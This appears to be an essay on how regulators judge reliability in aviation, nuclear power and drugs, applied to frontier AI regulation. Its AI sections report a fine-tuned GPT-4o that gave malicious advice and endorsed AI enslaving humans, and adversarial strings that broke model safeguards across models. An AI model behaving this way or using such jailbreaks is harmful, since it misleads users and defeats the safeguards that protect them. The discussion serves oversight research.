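Showing that one computer fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on one test bench. Engineers have then multiplied the failure probabilities of individual computers to estimate the reliability of systems that use several.

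But the failures have to be independent. If one computer failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, the aircraft will lose all three once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. To meet the target, shared causes must account for fewer than one failure in a million. Engineers could run the three computers together and count how often they all fail at once, but they would again need billions of hours to get a useful answer.

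A single cause sometimes disables a part and its backups together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as a faulty instrument. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided out of the ash. In 1989 a DC-10's tail engine burst, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Backups can also fail while they sit idle. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part did so little work that it could break without anyone noticing.

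Engineers can be wrong to rely on a part's good record when they move it into a different machine. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Engineers had carried over its guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked without trouble. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so the software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down too.

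### Judging a new airliner by the old ones

Airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict, even though the reasoning above implies that nobody could certify one to a standard of one failure in a billion hours. It also implies that nobody could build one to that standard, since designers have to foresee the same failures as regulators.

Downer argues that the FAA's engineers rely on a different method from the one described in its paperwork. In his account, they look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the proposed changes won't make things worse, and expect the new type to do about as well. An army judges the reliability of its rifles in a similar way, by counting how often they have jammed.

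Regulators can use the service records of earlier airliners to judge new ones because the designs change little. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Military aircraft fail far more often than airliners. Air forces accept this for the sake of performance, and in effect they test new technology for the civil industry.

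The Boeing 787's batteries show how wrong a prediction can be without a long service record to support it. No earlier airliner had used lithium-ion batteries as its main batteries. Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight-hours. Two batteries emitted smoke within two weeks in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

The 787 also points to a weakness in Downer's account. He treats its composite structure as a modest step, but he cites research by Slayton and Spinardi that found many aviation engineers consider it radical. Without an independent measure of how big a change is, analysts may be tempted to call an innovation small because it succeeded or large because it failed.

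### How much flying would settle it

Downer says that airlines fly so much that their records can test even the billion-hour claims. The figures only partly support this. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 78.3 million flight-hours in 2025 and 1.97 billion since 1959, excluding Soviet, Russian and Chinese designs. That total is about a third short of the three billion hours needed, even if every jet since the 1950s counts as the same design. A single type falls much further short. If 1,000 aircraft flew ten hours a day for 25 years, they would log about 91 million hours, and a perfect record would show only that a system fails less than once in 30 million hours.

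The pooled record can test the total risk from all of an aircraft's systems, and regulators derived the billion-hour figure from that total. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk among them to get one per billion hours for each.

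If the world's jets had only just met the overall target in 2025, system failures would have caused about eight serious accidents. Boeing lists three fatal accidents of any kind that year. Only one of them, the crash of a 34-year-old cargo jet that lost an engine on take-off, clearly began with a failure of the aircraft. Boeing left out the Air India crash in June because investigators had not determined its cause. Even with that crash included, airliners did better than the target. Downer is therefore right that they reach the required level, although nobody has demonstrated that level for any individual system.

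### What the Comet taught

Learning from accidents brought the rate down. The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba. The airline stopped flying Comets, made changes to guard against the causes it could think of, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples.

Investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the skin split from a crack at the corner of a squarish opening. Repeated stretching had fatigued the metal, and the corners had concentrated the stress. The two aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights.

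De Havilland had tested for metal fatigue, and a section of fuselage had survived about 18,000 simulated flights. But the company had already used the same section for a strength test at about twice the normal pressure. That test had stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet. The engineers had no reason to think this mattered until aircraft crashed.

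Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The lesson was still useful decades later because manufacturers kept building airliners as pressurised metal tubes. If the industry had switched to a very different structure in 1960, it would have had to discover the new weak points in the same way. A stable design keeps old experience relevant, and that experience exposes faults that tests missed. The next aircraft will be safer only if engineers investigate and correct those faults. A regulator can predict a new type's reliability without this work, as long as the design resembles earlier ones and their failures were well counted.

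Engineers can hold a mistaken belief about even a familiar design for a long time. The designers of the Boeing 737 divided its skin into small panels with reinforcing straps, so that any tear would open a single flap and let the air out gently. In 1988 an old Aloha Airlines 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage above Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded but false belief. He expects more such accidents in innovative designs. These accidents are also likely to recur until someone corrects the belief, so investigating them is very useful.

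He contrasts them with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Perrow's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The same combination will probably never happen again, so investigators learn less from it.

The 737 has stayed in production long enough to show what refinement can do. Boeing counts hull losses, accidents that damage an aircraft beyond economic repair:

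| 737 generation | Entered service | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| -100 and -200 | 1968 | 1.76 |
| -300 to -500 | 1984 | 0.88 |
| -600 to -900 | 1998 | 0.16 |

The design doesn't explain all of the improvement, since pilot training and air traffic control also got better over the same decades. The 737 MAX, which had two crashes, interrupted this trend, with a rate of 0.27.

### Concorde

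Concorde differed from the standard design about as much as a passenger aircraft could. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, a nose that tilted down for landing, and engines mounted in pairs, which Downer says the rules forbid on other airliners. Only 14 entered service, and by his count they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. He concludes that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

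His figures need some correction. He says the 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period, but an earlier edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) counts only 429.9 million flights by all Western-built jets since 1959. The losses and loss rates in that edition imply a little over 100 million flights for the 737 and about 88,000 for Concorde. On those numbers, Concorde's loss rate was 11.4 aircraft per million flights, about seven times the rate of 1.65 for all jets.

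One crash is also very little evidence. If Concorde had been as safe as the average jet, the chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights would still have been 13.5%. Its earlier tyre bursts are stronger evidence. The crash began when a tyre burst on take-off and a piece of it struck the wing, causing a fuel leak and a fire. Tyres had already burst on take-off four times between 1979 and 1981, according to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*. In a fleet of thousands, this weakness would probably have caused a disaster sooner, and engineers would have fixed it sooner.

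So the aviation industry learned, over seventy years, how to make one kind of aircraft reliable, not how to make complex machines reliable in general. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) applies the same reasoning to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence.

### Too few reactors, too many designs

Nuclear regulators have much less operating data. About 400 power reactors were running worldwide in 2011. If 400 reactors had run for 60 years without a meltdown, those 24,000 reactor-years would show only that meltdowns happen less than once in 8,000 reactor-years. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the AP1000's designers calculate about once in two million. To confirm the AP1000 figure, 400 reactors would have to run for 15,000 years without such damage.

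The actual record is worse than that imaginary one. Downer quotes two estimates of the rate of serious meltdowns, one every 3,000 reactor-years and one every 1,300 to 3,600. The rate depends partly on whether the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down, is counted as one accident or three. At one every 3,000 reactor-years, a world with 400 reactors would have a meltdown every seven or eight years. None has happened in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. Reactors may have become safer, but even at the old rate there was about a one in seven chance of having no meltdown in that time.

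Pooling the records is also harder to justify than it is for airliners. Most reactors use ordinary water as coolant, either kept liquid under pressure or allowed to boil. Others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods of its site. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts in other countries stressed how different their own plants were. Downer points out that if these differences mean a meltdown in one design is no evidence about another, the same is true of decades without a meltdown.

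### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Without a usable record, regulators turn to probabilistic risk assessment, which uses estimates of how often a plant's parts will fail to calculate how often the plant will have a serious accident. Analysts take a starting event, such as a loss of power from the grid, and draw a tree of what could follow, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. They estimate the probability of each branch, mostly from records of pumps, valves and generators. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in a damaged core and add the results.

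Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing to start, and if both fail, the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. This path leads to a damaged core once in

20 × 50 × 50 × 10 = 500,000 years.

Now suppose that both generators are in the same basement, and that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators. If the crew then has an even chance of restoring power in time, the flood damages the core once in 2,000 years. That is 250 times as often as the first path, so an analyst who left out the flood would underestimate the risk of core damage by a factor of about 250, even with accurate generator figures. Fukushima's assessors made mistakes of this kind. According to Downer, they misjudged the tsunami risk and wrongly assumed that the backup generators would fail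 independently.

The method is better at finding a plant's weak points than at producing a trustworthy estimate of total risk. The first big assessment, which the NRC published in 1975, found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe break that most worried designers. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults, and operators made it worse by misreading the plant's condition. But two months before the accident, the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures.

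### Protection without proof

Engineers can reasonably reply to Downer that a plant can protect people even if nobody knows how often its core will melt. Designers leave wide safety margins, assume the worst where they are unsure, and put a strong containment building around the reactor. The reactor at Three Mile Island had such a building, unlike Chernobyl's. About half the core melted, but the containment held and people nearby received very little radiation.

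Nuclear power has also killed few people for the energy it produces. Our World in Data, a research site, puts the toll at about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes some 2,300 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but uses a low estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. A much higher estimate of 16,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl would raise the figure only to about 0.2.

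This reply is a strong argument for nuclear power over coal, but it doesn't make the probability calculations reliable. Containment is one more layer of redundancy, and an event that melts the core can also damage the containment. At Fukushima, the tsunami cut off the cooling. Heat and pressure then built up inside the containments, and radioactive material escaped. The low death rate is also based on the same small number of reactor-years, so one much worse accident could change the average.

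Downer's recommendations fit the engineers' reply better than one might expect. He thinks that if nobody can know how likely a meltdown is, regulators should examine its consequences, as an American study did in 1957. He wants evacuation plans that allow for catastrophic failures as well as small leaks, and he questions putting several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others.

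### Making reactors more alike

A country can also try to create the stability that aviation has. France built 58 reactors in three standard series, all run by one company, so a lesson from one plant usually applied to many others. But reactors of the same design also share faults. In late 2021 the company found cracks in the cooling-system pipes of one reactor, then in others, and at one point in 2022 it had 12 reactors shut for checks or repairs. That year France's nuclear output was the lowest in more than 30 years.

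American policy is now aimed mainly at speed. The presidential order of May 2025 that capped review times also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due in November 2026. It called for standardised applications for small reactors, which should help experience accumulate if companies build many copies. It also called for the agency to reconsider one of the conservative rules on which the engineers' reply depends, the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

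The order also resembles aviation's use of military experience. If the Defense or Energy Department has already tested a design, the NRC is to review only the risks that the new use adds. Test reactors should expose common faults, but ten of them running for two years without a meltdown would give only 20 reactor-years, enough to show that meltdowns happen less than once in about seven reactor-years. Many of the new designs also use molten salt, liquid sodium or helium instead of water, so most of the existing record doesn't apply to them.

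### AI models change in months

AI developers replace their designs far faster than aircraft or reactor manufacturers do. Cotra (2026) observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The research group METR, where Cotra works, estimates time horizons mainly from software tasks.

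By November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in the year the FDA takes to review a standard drug application.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace may also be slower outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up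 mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing.

For a regulator who relies on past records, these disagreements matter less than they might seem to, because even if Naam is right, developers replace their models within months, and the intervals may shrink. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range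 of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Changes that spread through the whole model

An engineer who replaces a pump in an aircraft can usually list the parts it touches, and the regulator can re-examine them. Further training can alter every weight in an AI model at once, and it may change behavior unrelated to what the developer meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers selected.

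Some parts of an AI service are more like a pump. A developer can replace the filter that screens users' requests without changing the model, so the model's service record still applies, at least to the requests that reach it. But most large improvements in capability come from new training.

Nearly all leading language models share a basic architecture, the transformer, and similar training methods, so some experience with one model applies to others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that broke the safeguards of small open-weight models, and the same strings often worked on commercial models that had not been used to find them. A weakness in one model is therefore a reason to look for it in others. But the transformer is a broad category of design, like the water-cooled reactor, and the severity of a weakness can vary widely within it. The strings worked on GPT-3.5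 most of the time but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One objection to the comparison is that AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful by showing which policies won't carry over. The reactor is the more instructive precedent here because its regulators have also had to judge new designs when experience with older ones was of little help.

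### What a billion conversations can reveal

One advantage AI has over reactors, and even over airliners, is how much it is used. At the 2025 rate, the world's jets would take 38 years to fly three billion hours, while a service that handles a billion messages a day reaches three billion messages in three days. The table shows what each record could establish with 95% confidence if it contained no failures.

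| Record | Amount of use | Failure rate it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All the jets Boeing counts, since 1959 | 1.97 billion flight-hours | More than 1 in 660 million hours |
| One airliner type, 1,000 aircraft for 25 years | 91 million flight-hours | More than 1 in 30 million hours |
| 400 reactors for 60 years | 24,000 reactor-years | More than 1 in 8,000 years |
| One AI model, a billion messages a day for 75 days | 75 billion messages | More than 1 in 25 billion messages |

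A message is a much smaller unit than a flight-hour, and the last row holds only if every failure is noticed. Everybody hears about an airliner crash, but a patient who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out, and the developer may never hear of it. If only one failure in 10,000 comes to light, a clean record of 75 billion messages rules out only failure rates above 1 in 2.5 million. At a billion messages a day, there could still be up to 400 failures every day.

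Experience in service is most useful for finding faults that are common, quick to appear and easy to recognise. GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days, was one of these. Developers can find broken tools, invented references and clumsy refusals in the same way, and short intervals between versions help because fixes reach users sooner.

Slow harms are much harder to establish. If heavy use of an AI companion takes a year to damage a teenager's friendships, and a new version appears every two and a half months, the teenager will have used about five versions by then. Researchers could pool the data from all five, but they would first have to show that the versions affected people in much the same way. Drug regulators can follow patients who took the same molecule throughout.

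Having many users also does little to expose a danger that comes with a new ability. Billions of harmless conversations with a model that can't help design a dangerous virus would be almost no evidence of how well the safeguards will hold in a successor that can. The aviation industry could rely on learning from its accidents because each one killed at most a few hundred people and left the industry able to investigate it.

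## A regulator that can see the industry and judge its claims

A regulator can't use trials and service records unless it receives them and understands what they mean. The fourth condition therefore has two parts, visibility and competence, which are easy to confuse. Visibility means knowing who is developing what and which tests they have run. Competence means being able to judge the results without relying on the firm that produced them.

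Research on antidepressants shows that people who are competent to judge evidence can still be misled when they see only part of it. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 of these drugs with what medical journals had published. The files covered 74 trials, of which the FDA had judged 38 positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, they had published 3 as failures and 11 as apparent successes, and had not published the remaining 22. A doctor who read every published trial, not knowing how many were missing, would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, appeared to favour the drug. The FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

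### How drug development stays in view

The FDA had all 74 trials because a company must register a drug with the agency before testing it in people. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the agency then follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. Trials also involve hospitals, outside statisticians and often public funders, so a company would struggle to hide one. Since 2007 American law has also required companies to list most trials in a public database and post the results, although many post them late or not at all.

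Other institutions incidentally make drug development visible. A company that wants a patent must describe its molecule publicly, usually years before approval. Insurers mostly pay only for drugs on their lists, and doctors need a licence to prescribe, so an unapproved drug has few paying customers. Some products still fall outside these controls, such as the nutritional supplements and cannabis grown for self-treatment that Carpenter and Ezell mention.

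Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may also depend partly on the industry being an oligopoly, with only a few firms, though they say that nobody has proved this. The drug industry has many firms, but not too many to manage, and far fewer work on any one disease.

The drug industry is weak support for the idea that an industry is easier to regulate when it has few firms, since the FDA received more than 3,000 requests to begin human testing in 2025, many of them from small companies. The cost of a trial may matter more than the number of firms, because nobody can spend tens of millions of dollars treating patients in hospitals without being noticed. The number of firms matters more when each review takes a lot of work. The Department of Agriculture can send inspectors to more than 6,000 meat plants, but no agency could give 6,000 products the years of expert review that a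 new airliner gets.

Regulation also makes firms easier for an agency to observe. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulated companies set up compliance departments, which produce data and explain the company to the agency. An industry may therefore seem too opaque to regulate partly because nobody has regulated it yet.

### The risk of capture

An industry with few firms is easier to regulate because there is less to watch, but its firms are also better placed to influence the regulator. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year and save the public $2 billion. If the industry has two equal firms, each loses $500 million a year and has good reason to fight the rule. If it has 1,000 equal firms, each loses $1 million and may leave the lobbying to the others. The public gains only about $6 per person, so few people will write to Congress to support the rule.

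Regulatory capture occurs when an industry dominates the agency that oversees it. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, traces the idea to economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago in the 1970s, who thought capture often happened because the agency depended on the industry for information. He quotes an FAA veteran who said of the industry that they "really own the FAA".

Downer is not sure this is a fair description, because manufacturers also want safe aircraft. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s gave the DC-10 a bad name, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and few bought its successor. Its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Official reviews of the FAA have repeatedly relied on this shared interest in safety to dismiss worries about conflicts of interest. Downer accepts the argument only in part. A manufacturer that has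 staked its survival on a new design is under pressure to accept more risk, and the FAA would be unnecessary if manufacturers' interests matched the public's exactly.

The merger also left the United States with one maker of large airliners. Both the FAA and Boeing know that shutting Boeing down would hurt airlines, suppliers and exports.

### Why Boeing's engineers check Boeing's aircraft

A regulator delegates when it uses the manufacturer's own staff to make some of its findings. Congress first allowed this in aviation in the 1920s. In the system Downer describes, the FAA appoints engineers, usually with 15 to 20 years in the industry, to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf. They stay on the manufacturer's payroll and often work on the aircraft they assess.

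In 1980 the FAA had about three of these designees for each member of its own certification staff. By 1992 the ratio was eleven to one, and in some specialties more than thirty to one. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 1993 that designees did 90% to 95% of the certification work.

Delegation saves the government money, but Downer thinks the main reason for it is that the manufacturer's engineers know more about the product. Even the test that fires birds into an engine depends on judgements that are hard for outsiders to make. The bird has to hit the engine where it will do the most harm, and engineers must work out where that is. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the legal limit at low altitude, but the FAA replied that a faster bird might put less stress on the blade because of how the blade slices it. The pilots'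 union doubted this. Settling the question takes close knowledge of how that particular blade bends and breaks, and most of the people who have that knowledge helped design the blade.

The problem grew as aircraft came to depend on computers. For the Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, the FAA delegated practically all the work on the flight management system. An internal review found that the agency's staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or check that it met the rules.

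Downer concludes that the FAA judges the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft themselves. Its staff couldn't design a flight computer, but they know enough to talk to the engineers who can, and over the years they learn who is careful and whom colleagues respect. Downer calls this second-order regulation. He also finds it at Britain's Ministry of Defence, where an official said that some teams in a firm could do safety-critical work, but that he wouldn't trust others in the same firm to program a fruit machine. In 1998 a committee of the National Research Council urged the FAA to regulate this way openly, by examining manufacturers' design teams instead of searching particular designs for faults.

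Drug regulators depend less on the companies they regulate. The main facts about a drug come from trials, and a statistician with the data can analyse them without having helped develop the drug. The FDA asks for the full data and reruns important analyses itself. Carpenter and Ezell note that European regulators long accepted summaries instead.

If Downer is right, an aviation regulator can never be fully competent in the sense defined above. It can rely on good judgement about people instead, but then it has to choose those people well, and they must be free to bring it bad news. The FAA weakened its control over both conditions in 2005, when it adopted a system that delegates authority to a company as a whole. From 2009, Boeing selected the engineers who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers.

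### The 737 MAX

Several official bodies investigated what happened next. They included Indonesia's transport safety committee, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, a committee of the House of Representatives, and a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required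 such training.

The version of MCAS that Boeing first described to the FAA worked only at high speed. It needed both a steep angle and unusually strong g-forces to activate, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled badly at low speed. Boeing dropped the g-force requirement and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. A reading from one sensor on the side of the nose was now enough to activate it. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

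Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the pilot's result.

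FAA staff paid little attention to MCAS, which Boeing had presented as an extension of an existing system. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In March 2016, within hours of Boeing approving a redesign that made MCAS stronger, its chief technical pilot had asked the FAA officials who decided on pilot training to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. The inspector general found that the FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger version, but that those officials and key certification engineers did not. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

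The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. Its engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019. By then, an FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

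China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on March 13, after most other major authorities, and kept the plane grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots now train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and about significant changes to those systems. The FAA again approves the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and Boeing's managers face penalties for interfering with those engineers. The agency must also check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features, including how quickly pilots will react, before it delegates findings about those features.

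### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline didn't need. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to it were empty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair, made no record of this, and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also faulted the FAA, whose audits had failed to deal with repeated problems in the factory's records.

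In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, written within weeks of the accident, Downer found it ominous that the error was so simple. When a design fault brings down an airliner, the cause is usually one that experts had no good reason to suspect. Fastening bolts, by contrast, is about the easiest part of making an aircraft reliable. He feared that a company that could get this wrong had also stopped making the expensive, hard-to-justify choices that rules can't enforce. He acknowledges that one accident is thin evidence for that. But a month later, an expert panel set up by the 2020 law reported a disconnect over safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce.

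The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. It continued to delegate work to Boeing, and in 2025 it granted a three-year renewal of the company's authority to act on its behalf. Since 2019 only FAA inspectors had issued airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 the agency began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line.

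### A broken model or a lapsed condition

The crashes could mean that aircraft regulation never worked the way people thought. If the FAA always depended on the skill and honesty of manufacturers, they deserve much of the credit for the safety record, and the agency had little protection once Boeing's priorities changed. Downer's own account of delegation gives this view some support.

But the FAA missed the fault in MCAS more because its engineers couldn't see the whole system than because they lacked competence. Any competent engineer who knew that one sensor could trigger the final version, and how far it could move the tail, would have asked what happened if the sensor failed. The FAA had such engineers, but the ones who needed to know hadn't learned how much the system had changed. The international panel found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the agency in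 fragments, so nobody there could easily put it together.

Delegation helped cause the problem. A little over 40 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing staff who acted for the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Second-order regulation depends on hearing engineers' doubts, and at Boeing many of those doubts reached a manager and went no further.

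The 737 MAX case looks more like a failure to maintain one of the aviation model's preconditions than a refutation of the model. But it does refute the idea that a regulator can safely leave the details to a company with a good record. Boeing's record was excellent, and the FAA's trust in it made the change to MCAS easier to miss.

### Which AI developers a regulator can see

The most capable AI models come from a handful of publicly known companies. Carpenter and Ezell expect rising training costs to keep the number small, though cheaper methods or improvements to existing models could bring in many smaller developers. They add that much less is known about how the AI industry is organised than about how the drug and banking industries are.

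Training a frontier model also takes so much computing power that others can notice it. Suppose a developer wants to use 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice manages 40% of that, needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds,

or about 40,000 years. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs around 145,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. A utility will notice a customer of that size, and so will a cloud company that rents out the chips. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could use such providers to detect training that a developer hasn't reported.

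This method has large gaps. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one of those chips can do in about four hours, and nobody outside would notice. Some of the biggest developers own their data centres, so no cloud company can report them. Chips that serve customers use electricity in much the same way as chips that train a model. And a regulator that detects a training run still doesn't know what the model can do or how the developer tested it. The regulator would learn roughly what the FDA learns from a patent filing, which is that a product is on its way.

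### Models at work before release

Developers also use their own models before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and argue that a company's most advanced systems will be used this way first, especially for AI research. A company whose models speed up its own research has a reason to keep the best one from competitors, which would leave outsiders knowing less about that model than about the ones it releases.

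An approval rule that applies only at release would miss the period when a developer uses an AI system internally. Drug companies gain less from an unapproved product than AI developers do, because an untested molecule doesn't help them invent the next one. Stix and colleagues find closer parallels in the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, some of which apply before anything goes on sale. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and Europe, and found that most of the definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. California went further in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials can see a company's conclusions in these summaries, but they need more information to check them.

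### Who could judge the results

Competence may be harder to get. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Britain's AISI has shown that a government body can test frontier models well, but it depends on developers for access.

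Outsiders with enough access can test an AI model's behaviour much as a statistician can analyse a drug trial. But to know whether the developer chose the right tests, or whether a change in training invalidated an earlier result, they need the kind of inside knowledge that Boeing's engineers have about an aircraft.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private auditors with deep access to confidential information, partly so that the public needn't depend entirely on governments' expertise. They define four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. The MAX shows why both points matter, since the FAA's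 engineers were relying on a description of MCAS that had been accurate before the redesign.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

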